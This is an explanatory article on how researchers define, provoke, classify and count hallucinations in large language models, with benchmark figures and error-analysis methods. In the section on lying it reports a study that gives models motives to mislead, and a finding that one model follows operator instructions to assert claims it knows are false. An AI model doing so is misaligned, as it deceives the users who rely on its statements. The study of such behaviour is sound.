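# Probing large language models for hallucinations and feeding the errors back

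## What a hallucination is, and what it means to probe for one

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a large language model that is either false or unsupported by the model's sources. A chatbot hallucinates when it gives a wrong birthday for a real person, cites a court case that never took place, or adds something to a summary that is not in the original document. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. It now also covers errors in summaries and in answers about the world, as well as software agents' reports of clicking a button that does not exist. Probing for hallucinations means asking a model questions designed to provoke such errors, so that people can study them, count them and use them to improve the next version.

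### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It returned three different dates, all wrong.

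Developers set the model's probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters (internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they use example dialogues, human ratings and automatic scores to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, which is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Information about later events can reach a model only through the prompt, for example by web search. The system sends a query and adds the retrieved pages to the prompt, and the model continues from the longer text. It still draws tokens from its probabilities, and it can still misreport a page in its prompt.

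Pretraining doesn't check sentences against the world, and its text carries no labels for true and false. What a model learns from the text depends on how regular the subject is. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in nearly every sentence, so a large model seldom gets them wrong, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares this to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm could learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

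A model can therefore write fluently and still get facts wrong. It learns to write well from everything it reads, but it may learn a particular date from a single obituary, and if it gets that date wrong, the sentence will read just as well. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that older and weaker systems wrote nonsense, which made their errors obvious. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that even specialists in medicine and law find current models' errors hard to spot.

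### Three definitions

Some writers use "hallucination" for every kind of bad content. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated. This broad definition is fine in conversation, but it doesn't work for testing because a tester has to know what to compare the answer with. The three main candidates are the world, the text supplied with the question, and the model's training text.

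Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, judged against facts about the world. A tester can therefore use any question with a settled answer. If a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for example, the tester can check the official list of laureates and see that Jon Fosse won, without access to the model's training data. However, the record may be disputed, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had any chance of learning the right one.

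The older definition compares a model's output with the text it was given, and summarization researchers still use it. A summary contains a hallucination if it says something the document does not support, even if that claim is true. This is the easiest of the three definitions to apply because the tester has all the evidence. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary saying the company beat it counts as a hallucination, even if the article is mistaken. The definition does not apply to most questions people ask a chatbot, because they come without a document.

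For those questions, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the training data as the standard for judging answers. HalluLens is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. It counts an answer as hallucinated when it is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, called factuality. This definition is useful because it distinguishes errors a model introduces from errors it learned from its training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that the developers of most advanced models trained them on it. They also ask about things that do not exist, which no training text can describe.

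Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, broadly accept this definition but object to using Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data, because a model may have learned a fact from another source that disagrees with Wikipedia. They define hallucination by grounding, meaning whether a statement is supported by the source it rests on or cites. An output is hallucinated if neither the knowledge in the model's parameters nor the documents in its prompt support it. They treat retrieval errors (the search brought back an irrelevant page), stale or skewed training data, and faulty reasoning as separate problems. To test grounding, they instruct the target model, the model under test, to cite a source for its factual claims, then check that the source exists and contains what the model attributes to it. This is workable, and better than guessing at training data, but it tests something slightly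 different from the definition, since a model may have solid support for a fact in its parameters and still fail by citing the wrong page.

Liu and colleagues argue that all such definitions have one form. Each presupposes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The tester breaks an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into its single claims *C(y)*, and finds each claim true, false or unknown by the chosen reference. Then

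*y* hallucinates if and only if some claim *c* in *C(y)* has *T(x, c)* = false,

where *T* is the function that assigns the verdicts. Their example is a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by the question where he lives. "He is fictional and has no real address" contradicts the supplied text and agrees with the world, so a researcher on summarization and a researcher on general question answering would mark it differently. A claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% says little until its makers name the reference. They must also say what happens to the unknowns. Zhang and colleagues count every unverifiable statement about the world as a hallucination and Liu and colleagues do not, so the same answers can produce two different totals.

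### Hard cases

Five awkward cases show where the definitions part company.

| Case | False about the world? | Unsupported by the supplied text? | Inconsistent with the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky correct guess | No | Does not apply without a text | Unsupported, if the data held no answer |
| Outdated fact | Yes | Only if a newer text is in the prompt | No |
| True claim, invented citation | The claim no, the citation yes | Yes, if the text lacks the citation | The citation yes |
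| Wrong sum | Yes | Yes, if the figures are in the prompt | Disputed |
| Fiction on request | Exempt | Only if it breaks the user's premises | Exempt |

A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. A tester with a record of birthdays will mark that answer correct, even though it is as much a guess as the wrong ones. The tester can't detect the guessing from a single reply but often can by asking again, as the three dates for Kalai show.

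Unlike ordinary usage, Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes answers that are wrong only because the training data is outdated. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is faithful to the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination under their definition. If a document states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The distinction should matter to developers because fresher data or a web search would fix the Tokyo answer but not the Paris one.

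A true claim can come with an invented citation, so the tester has to judge the claim and the citation separately. Fan and colleagues mark the whole as hallucinated if either the reference or the content is wrong. In one of their examples, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a real set of factual questions, but said it covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators require answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

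Papers disagree on whether errors in simple arithmetic or counting are hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude wrong sums, treating 1 + 1 = 3 as a reasoning error. Kalai and colleagues include a similar mistake. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, which they class as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt. They attribute it partly to tokenization, since the model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word and counts correctly. Consulting a source or running a search would not have prevented the error, which is a good reason to record such errors separately.

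Fiction is the easiest of the five. Kalai and colleagues exempt it, and in Liu and colleagues' terms, the story itself becomes the reference world. The exemption covers only the fiction the user asked for. If a novelist asks for a plot set in Victorian London and then for a reading list on the period, it covers the plot but not the reading list.

### Lying, gaps in knowledge, and saying "I don't know"

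A model lies when it says something it internally represents as false. A model that hallucinates has no better answer available, or at least isn't suppressing one for a purpose. Both can produce the same sentence, so a test has to vary the circumstances to distinguish them. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) does this by asking questions to which the model knows the true answer, and adding instructions that tell it to mislead or give it a motive to, such as selling a product at any cost. The paper defines the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent) and the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth) without that intent. The second formula is crude because it counts anything short of the truth as a hallucination, but the comparison is the right one. Anthropic also reports lying and hallucination separately. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to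 follow an operator's instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, provided it judges that they would do little harm. That finding is about honesty under pressure, so giving the model more knowledge would not fix the problem.

Every model lacks most facts, but a gap in its knowledge leads to a hallucination only when the model fills it with an assertion. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, praises the shop's unique collections. A model may also fail a question even though it has the relevant knowledge. To check for this, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reword the failed question without adding hints and ask it again. If any version brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or out of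 reach, although another rewording might still have brought it out.

When a model does not know the answer, the honest response is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Fan and colleagues instruct their judge not to count abstentions as hallucinations. Hedged answers are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group answers such as "I am not sure, but maybe" with abstention, and reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that the model states without any sign of doubt, because these give the reader no cue to check. They argue that plausibility alone no longer usefully distinguishes hallucinations from other errors, since nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of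 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but abstaining too often makes it less useful. Kalai and colleagues observe that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor assistant. Real models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

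To abstain at the right moments a model needs calibration, which is agreement between confidence and success. The standard illustration is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if, among the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, it rained on about 70%, and likewise for every other figure she uses. For a model the condition is

P(correct | confidence = *t*) = *t*, for every level of confidence *t*.

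A model can be calibrated without being accurate. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and says 30% every morning, is calibrated but can't tell anyone which days will be wet. Calibration can also be easier for a model that knows less. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer. Post-training can make calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. One suspected cause is scoring that gives a guess a better chance of points than an abstention.

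### The cycle of probing

Finding and using these errors is a five-step cycle: provoke, judge, sort, count, and feed back. A single invented citation can illustrate all five steps.

The tester begins with a probe, a question or conversation designed to provoke an error. Fan and colleagues made up the title of a physics paper, "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", and asked models who wrote it. Suppose a target model replies with two surnames, a journal and a year.

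A judge, which may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure, now decides whether the answer is hallucinated. Here the decision is easy because the tester knows the paper does not exist. If the paper were real but obscure, the judge would have to search for it and might miss it. An answer judged to be hallucinated is called a failure case.

Sorting a failure means comparing it with others. If the model also supplies page numbers and editors for other imaginary papers, the tester has found an error mode, a pattern of failures of the same kind. A developer can act on a pattern such as "invents publication details for papers that do not exist", but not on one bad answer about metamaterials.

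The tester then counts the errors. Suppose the tester asks about 50 imaginary papers and 50 real but little-known ones. The model invents details for 12 of the imaginary papers and abstains on 38. On the real ones, it gives 20 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and abstains on 12. That makes 30 hallucinations, which is 30% of the 100 questions and 60% of the 50 answers the model attempted. Both figures are hallucination rates, and a reader can't interpret either without knowing its denominator. Neither figure measures prevalence, which is how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because few people ask about papers invented to trip the model.

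Testers and developers can feed an error back in two ways. The tester can add the question to a regression set, a collection of past failures on which the developers test every new version. The tester shouldVadd a question about a real paper too, so that a version that refuses every question does not pass. The developers can also train on the error, for instance on examples where the correct reply to a made-up title is that no such paper was found. A model trained this way may have learned only the titles it saw, so the next round of probing needs new titles.

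## Kinds of hallucination and how errors are sorted into them

A judge's verdict that an answer is hallucinated doesn't show a developer what to change. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, describes three styles of labelling. Some benchmarks record only whether, or how badly, an answer is hallucinated, which is enough to filter out bad answers or compute a rate. Others record how a statement relates to the evidence, for example whether the evidence contradicts it or doesn't address it. The third style uses task-specific lists of failures, such as a faulty reasoning step. These lists are the most useful for deciding what to fix, but they are hard to reuse for other tasks, as a list made for court citations is little help with recipes.

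### What the answer conflicts with

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, sorted hallucinations by their relation to a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination can't be confirmed or ruled out from the source. In one of their examples, an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one. Such an addition may be true, and even useful as background, but Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat these additions with caution, although they tolerate more of them in chat, where a reply has to be engaging as well as faithful.

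Because most questions to a chatbot come without a source text, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts hallucinations mainly into factuality and faithfulness errors. Factuality hallucinations are claims that conflict with facts about the world or that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the text the user supplied, or the answer's own reasoning.

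Factuality hallucinations have two subtypes. In a factual contradiction, the model gets a checkable fact wrong, either by naming the wrong thing (Thomas Edison as inventor of the telephone) or by getting a relation wrong (Edison as inventor of the light bulb, which he only improved). In a factual fabrication, no evidence supports the claim. Asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower, a model replied that the work wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Huang and colleagues also count overclaims as fabrications, such as the statement in the same answer that the tower is widely recognized as the start of green architecture.

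Faithfulness errors have three subtypes. A model shows an instruction inconsistency if it is told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and answers "Paris" instead. A summary has a context inconsistency if it places the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. A solution has a logical inconsistency if it correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

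Zhang and colleagues use a similar scheme with confusingly similar names. "Input-conflicting" hallucinations contradict the user's text, "context-conflicting" hallucinations contradict the model's own earlier text, and "fact-conflicting" hallucinations contradict facts about the world. In an example of the context-conflicting kind, an answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and later names his predecessor, Stern.

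Bang and colleagues object that neither scheme considers whether an answer agrees with the model's training data. In HalluLens, they reuse the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with new meanings. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. The table classifies five answers under each of the three main schemes.

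| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary says 2021, article says 2019 | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| Summary adds trials in China that the article does not mention | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic, perhaps also extrinsic |
| "Edison invented the light bulb" (no document) | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factual contradiction | Not a hallucination, if the training data says so |
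| "The Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger" (no document) | Extrinsic, on the same condition | Factual fabrication | Extrinsic |
| "2*x* = 8, so *x* = 3" | No clear place | Logical inconsistency | No clear place |

The wrong date is the only error that every paper classifies in essentially the same way. The claim about trials in China moves from extrinsic to intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definitions, because they count anything the input doesn't support as intrinsic. Their two definitions overlap here, since the article doesn't refute the claim either, and the claim would also be extrinsic if the training data lacked it. When a paper reports a rate of "extrinsic hallucination", readers therefore have to find out whose definition it follows.

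Researchers disagree about how to classify the Edison answer. Huang and colleagues also use it to illustrate an "imitative falsehood", a misconception that a model repeats from its training text. Bang and colleagues would exempt it, as they exempt outdated facts, if some part of the training data supports it. That condition is hard to check. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that popular sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, don't fit neatly into the "extrinsic" category, because researchers generally haven't established that the training data contained the answers.

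Ji's division is still the most practical for a tool that summarizes documents, because it separates misreading a document from adding to it. Huang's suits a general assistant, which can fail in all of these ways. Bang's is useful mainly to a developer who can search the training data.

### Narrower categories that suggest a repair

Citing a paper that doesn't exist and misreporting a real one both leave an answer without support, but the two errors need to be handled differently. Fan and colleagues therefore record them separately in HalluHard. A reference failure means that the cited source doesn't exist or that its details don't match a real one. A content failure means that the source doesn't say what the model attributes to it. They tested models from late 2025 on research questions, with and without web search. Under their judge's rules, a claim that fails on reference also fails on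 content, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate gives roughly the share of claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't say.

| Model | Reference failure | Content failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3 points |
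| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5 points |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It also halved the share of claims that misreport a real source (content failures) for Opus 4.5, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining content failures occur because the models could not read the full text. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedic pages. If this explanation is right, a developer with many content failures should first try putting whole documents in the prompt.

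HalluHard sorts hallucinations in answers to programming questions into three categories. The model may tell the user to install a package or version that doesn't exist, such as "pandas-pro". It may import something that a real package doesn't contain, such as "dataframe" from the numerical library NumPy. Or it may call an invented function, or a real one with an invented argument, such as "ignore_comments" for Python's standard JSON reader. Errors in function calls were the most common. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that names of functions and titles of papers recur all over the web, whereas details of what a function does or what a paper found appear mostly in the full documentation or text. A script can look up a package name in a public index and try an import in seconds, but to catch a bad argument it has to run the call or consult the documentation.

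### Building categories from logged conversations

Existing categories don't cover every error. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested AI tools on document-based questions for journalism, started from a published taxonomy and coded the answers sentence by sentence. Most errors that fit no category were labelled "miscellaneous", and new types for journalism were then built from patterns among them.

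Many product teams start from their own logs instead of the published taxonomy. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, call this error analysis. In their guide *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025, revised September 2026), they say that someone who knows the subject should read at least 30 traces, the complete records of users' interactions with the system, before any software makes suggestions. For each trace, the reader writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong, because an early error can cause later ones. Results from HalluHard offer some support for that rule, since about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a conversation's first answer, depending on the model, reappeared in later answers.

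The reader next groups notes that describe the same kind of failure and counts the notes in each group. A language model can propose groups and search the remaining traces for more cases, and the reader accepts or rejects its suggestions. The reader stops when new traces no longer add or change a group. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) adds that a note should be clear enough for a new employee to follow, and that a team should keep to fewer than ten main categories.

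Suppose a town library has a chatbot that searches the library's web pages and answers from what it finds. A librarian reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, finds an error in 40, and writes a note on each of those. One note reads "Said the Northside branch closes at 8, page in the prompt says 6," and another reads "Offered to book a study room. We don't take bookings." The 40 notes fall into four groups.

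| Way of failing | Count | In Huang's scheme | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a service the library does not have | 14 | Factual fabrication | List the real services in the bot's instructions |
| Misstates a page in the prompt | 11 | Context inconsistency | Check each answer against the page before sending it |
| Repeats an outdated page | 9 | Factual contradiction | Update or delete the page |
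| Invents details when the search finds nothing | 6 | Factual fabrication | Have the bot say that it found nothing |

Half of the failures are what Huang calls factual fabrications, but they need two different repairs. Fixing the outdated pages doesn't require changing the model.

Suppose also that the librarian had seen three of the groups after 30 conversations and the fourth after 60, and that the last 40 revealed no new groups. Stopping there is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. An error mode that appears in one conversation in a hundred has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being absent from a random sample of 100. The counts are also less reliable if software chose the traces. Searching for more examples of known failures helps people understand them, but it inflates their groups, so any estimate of how common each failure is should come from a random sample.

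Counting errors by type can show a team that its assumptions were wrong. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes Nurture Boss's apartment-leasing assistant. It hallucinated, for instance by offering a virtual tour that wasn't available, but awkward conversation flow, failure to hand the user over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling together made up more than 60% of all problems. This is why Husain and Shankar advise against starting with an off-the-shelf "hallucination" score. They would use such a score only to sort traces, so that a person can read those with the highest and lowest values.

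The reader's standards also shift while reading traces. Husain, following a paper by Shankar and others, calls this criteria drift. While judging database queries written by an assistant, Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb realized that he had been treating edge cases inconsistently. Early traces therefore need a second look whenever a category changes. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool of Shankar's that makes this easier by checking earlier records for each new pattern while a person annotates. ProbeLLM automates both the search for errors and the clustering of failures.

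### Do annotators agree on the category?

A category is of little use if two careful people would put the same error in different places. Studies often report the percentage of cases on which annotators agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

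Correcting for chance can considerably change how good the agreement between annotators looks. *HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, has 12 types of hallucination. Three annotators each checked whether the labels in 100 samples marked the right words and gave the right type. Pairs of annotators agreed on 66% to 76% of the samples. The two who agreed on 76% had each approved 80% of the labels, so they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.25. The pair at 66% did no better than chance. According to *HalluScope*, the annotators usually agreed that a passage was hallucinated but differed over its type.

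*HalluVerse25* (2025) reports much higher agreement on the type of error, with kappas of 0.748 in English, 0.719 in Arabic and 0.805 in Turkish. But its annotators compared each correct sentence with a version that had an error deliberately inserted, which is easier than sorting real failures, where annotators have no such pair to compare.

Borderline cases lower agreement between annotators. *FaithBench* (2024) grades hallucinations in summaries by severity and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.748 for the clear classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It dropped to 0.679 when harmless additions were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases had their own class. Discussion also affects agreement. When the annotators worked independently in the first round, agreement could be as low as zero, and a second round raised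 it substantially. A high published figure may therefore reflect agreement reached after annotators discussed their differences.

Some types of hallucination are harder to label than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones on records of AI agents carrying out industrial tasks. Agreement (kappa) was at least 0.595 for types a reader can recognize from local evidence, such as factual and procedural errors. It was at most 0.211 for logical and referential errors, which a reader can recognize only by comparing several steps. These figures compare people with a model, so the model's weakness accounts for some of the gap. But according to the paper, two qualified reviewers may also reasonably disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference.

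HalluHard's two questions leave less room for disagreement. Two annotators agreed on whether the reference was sound for 93.5% of claims, and on whether it supported the content for 92.5%. These percentages aren't corrected for chance and come from only ten answers, with about 120 claims. Most disputes about references concerned vague citations with only an author and a year. On content, one annotator wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. A written rule could settle both kinds of dispute.

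A team can also avoid the problem by appointing one expert to decide, which hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends for most small and medium-sized companies. This keeps the categories consistent with one person's view. It can't show whether a second expert would have defined the categories the same way, so a larger team that shares the work needs to measure agreement.

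### Topics, overlaps and repairs

Grouping errors by subject, which is what a reader notices first, can put failures with different causes in the same category. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a language model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second a speed problem. The library could make the same mistake. If 16 of its 40 failures concern opening hours, they might include 7 misread pages, 5 outdated pages and 4 inventions, which no single repair would fix.

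Recording each error's topic in a separate column is still worthwhile. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorted the errors of an Arabic-language model into 5 broad types and 22 narrow ones. Fabrications made up 11.1% of errors overall but 28.7% of those in geography. A developer who saw only the overall figure would miss this difference.

One answer can also contain several errors, as when a model names the wrong person and then invents a source to back it up. *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels individual passages, so it would record both errors. Husain and Shankar's basic method would record only the first. *FaithBench*, when it measures agreement, keeps only the most severe label in each summary. The same answers therefore yield different counts, and two teams can't compare their most common types of error without knowing which rule each used.

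An error's category is a less certain guide to the right repair than the taxonomies suggest. The clearest evidence of a link comes from HalluHard, where search helped much more reliably with invented references than with misreported ones. At Nurture Boss, the team sorted the failures in handling dates, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. The result is encouraging for a narrow category, but it is a before-and-after figure from one company, reported by its consultant, with no comparison group.

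To guide repair, Lamba and colleagues sort hallucinations by whether they arise from the data, training or generation, and match each remedy to the causes it addresses. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, because gaps in the data can combine with the randomness of generation to produce a single error. The cause is also rarely clear from the answer. If a library's chatbot gives the wrong closing time, the search may have missed the page with the hours, or the model may have misread it.

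A small experiment can often reveal the cause of an error. Husain and Shankar describe a shopping bot that gives the wrong return policy on the fourth turn of a conversation. They would ask the bot the same question without the earlier turns. If it fails again, it probably lacks the information or the search isn't finding it. If it answers correctly, it lost track of something earlier in the conversation. For systems that retrieve documents, they would first check whether the right document reached the prompt, and work on how the model uses it only once the search is reliable.

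## Questions written to make a model hallucinate

Ordinary factual questions now expose few errors in a strong model. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, with web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, so there is little room for a higher score. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, the hallucination rate of the GPT-5 family fell to around 1% even without search.

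Testers who want to see errors aim their questions at a particular weakness in the model. They need to know the right answer in advance, even if it is only "no such mountain exists". Writing questions in pairs that differ in one respect also helps, because a difference in the answers then suggests a cause.

### Rare facts and invented things

In a side experiment to HalluHard, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things and put them to models. The questions fell into seven groups of 50. Two groups covered real works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and real research papers with fewer than 50 citations. One example is "What are the dimensions of the artwork 'Surface 6' by Abir Karmakar?", which few web pages answer. Two more groups used the same question templates for made-up artworks and papers, as in "Which gallery represents the artwork 'Fragments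 of the Lost Meridian' by Aisha K. Belmonte?" The other three groups asked about extremely obscure or fabricated matters in geography, history and science, such as the height of the imaginary Mount Everbriar.

The models tended to abstain on invented artworks and papers and to guess about obscure real ones. One might have expected the invented items to cause more trouble, since any specific answer about them must be false.

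Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a real but obscure item usually leaves some trace in the training text, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. A model trained on text that mentions a painter a few times may have learned what sort of work he makes and how large it tends to be. It can then guess a plausible size with some chance of being right, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. An invented title gives the model much less to base a guess on. Bang and colleagues also found that models can often recognize that something doesn't exist.

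The explanation is a hypothesis, since nobody counted how often each item appeared in the training data. The invented names may also have been too easy to spot. "Mount Everbriar" and "Port-Lys", an imaginary town in one of the history questions, sound like places in a fantasy novel, and more ordinary names might have fooled more models. Either way, a model that passes a test on imaginary papers may still invent details of real ones, so a tester needs questions about both.

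Programming questions offer some further evidence that rarity matters. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its answers about Python, one of the most widely used languages, and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, which has far fewer users. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which hallucinated in 20.0% of its answers about Python and 23.3% of those about Elixir.

### False premises and questions with no answer

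A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", when she won only two. Asking for the height of Mount Everbriar, which doesn't exist, also rests on a false premise, but a model may know nothing about that name, while it almost certainly knows about Curie. If the model gives a year for her third prize, the likely weakness is that it answers questions without challenging their premises. The tester can check by asking separately how many Nobel Prizes she won.

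People also ask about false claims without assuming that they are true. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting such questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Its reporters asked a neutral question about each claim just before they published their fact check of it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models they asked described an AI-generated picture of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. When the reporters asked whether Prince William had challenged the Mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

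When the reporters asked again after their articles appeared, some models gave corrected answers, often citing Full Fact, but others repeated the error. The figure of 39 is a count, not a rate, and these questions were harder than most because they concerned claims already circulating as true. Breaking news is also hard, even without a false premise, because reliable sources may not exist yet.

Other questions can't be answered because nobody knows the answer or because the question leaves out a necessary detail. "A farmer sells 12 of her sheep. How many are left?" can't be answered without the original number, and a good reply asks for it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, including questions with false premises, unknown answers and missing details. They tested 20 models and found that larger models were little better at abstaining. Training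 models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. A plausible cause is that such training rewards a model for reaching a final answer and seldom for noticing that a problem has none.

Fan and colleagues got a more mixed result with their short questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The two studies used different models and different questions. They also tested different skills, since a model could get better at noticing that an arithmetic problem is missing a number and worse at noticing that it doesn't know a painting's size. Neither study is enough to support the general claim that reasoning reduces hallucination.

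### Misconceptions and familiar associations

*TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, has 817 questions about common myths and misconceptions, in 38 categories. One question is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" The answer is no, but the myth is widespread, and a model trained to predict text may repeat it. The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This surprised many researchers, who were used to larger models doing better at almost everything. A larger model imitates its training text more closely, including the myths in it.

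Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since put far more work into post-training, and the questions have been public for years, so a current model may have seen the answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 test of chatbots, covered topics such as voter ID and asylum support. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

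A related weakness has lasted longer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to use a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the familiar association between short distances and walking overrides the fact that the car has to be there too.

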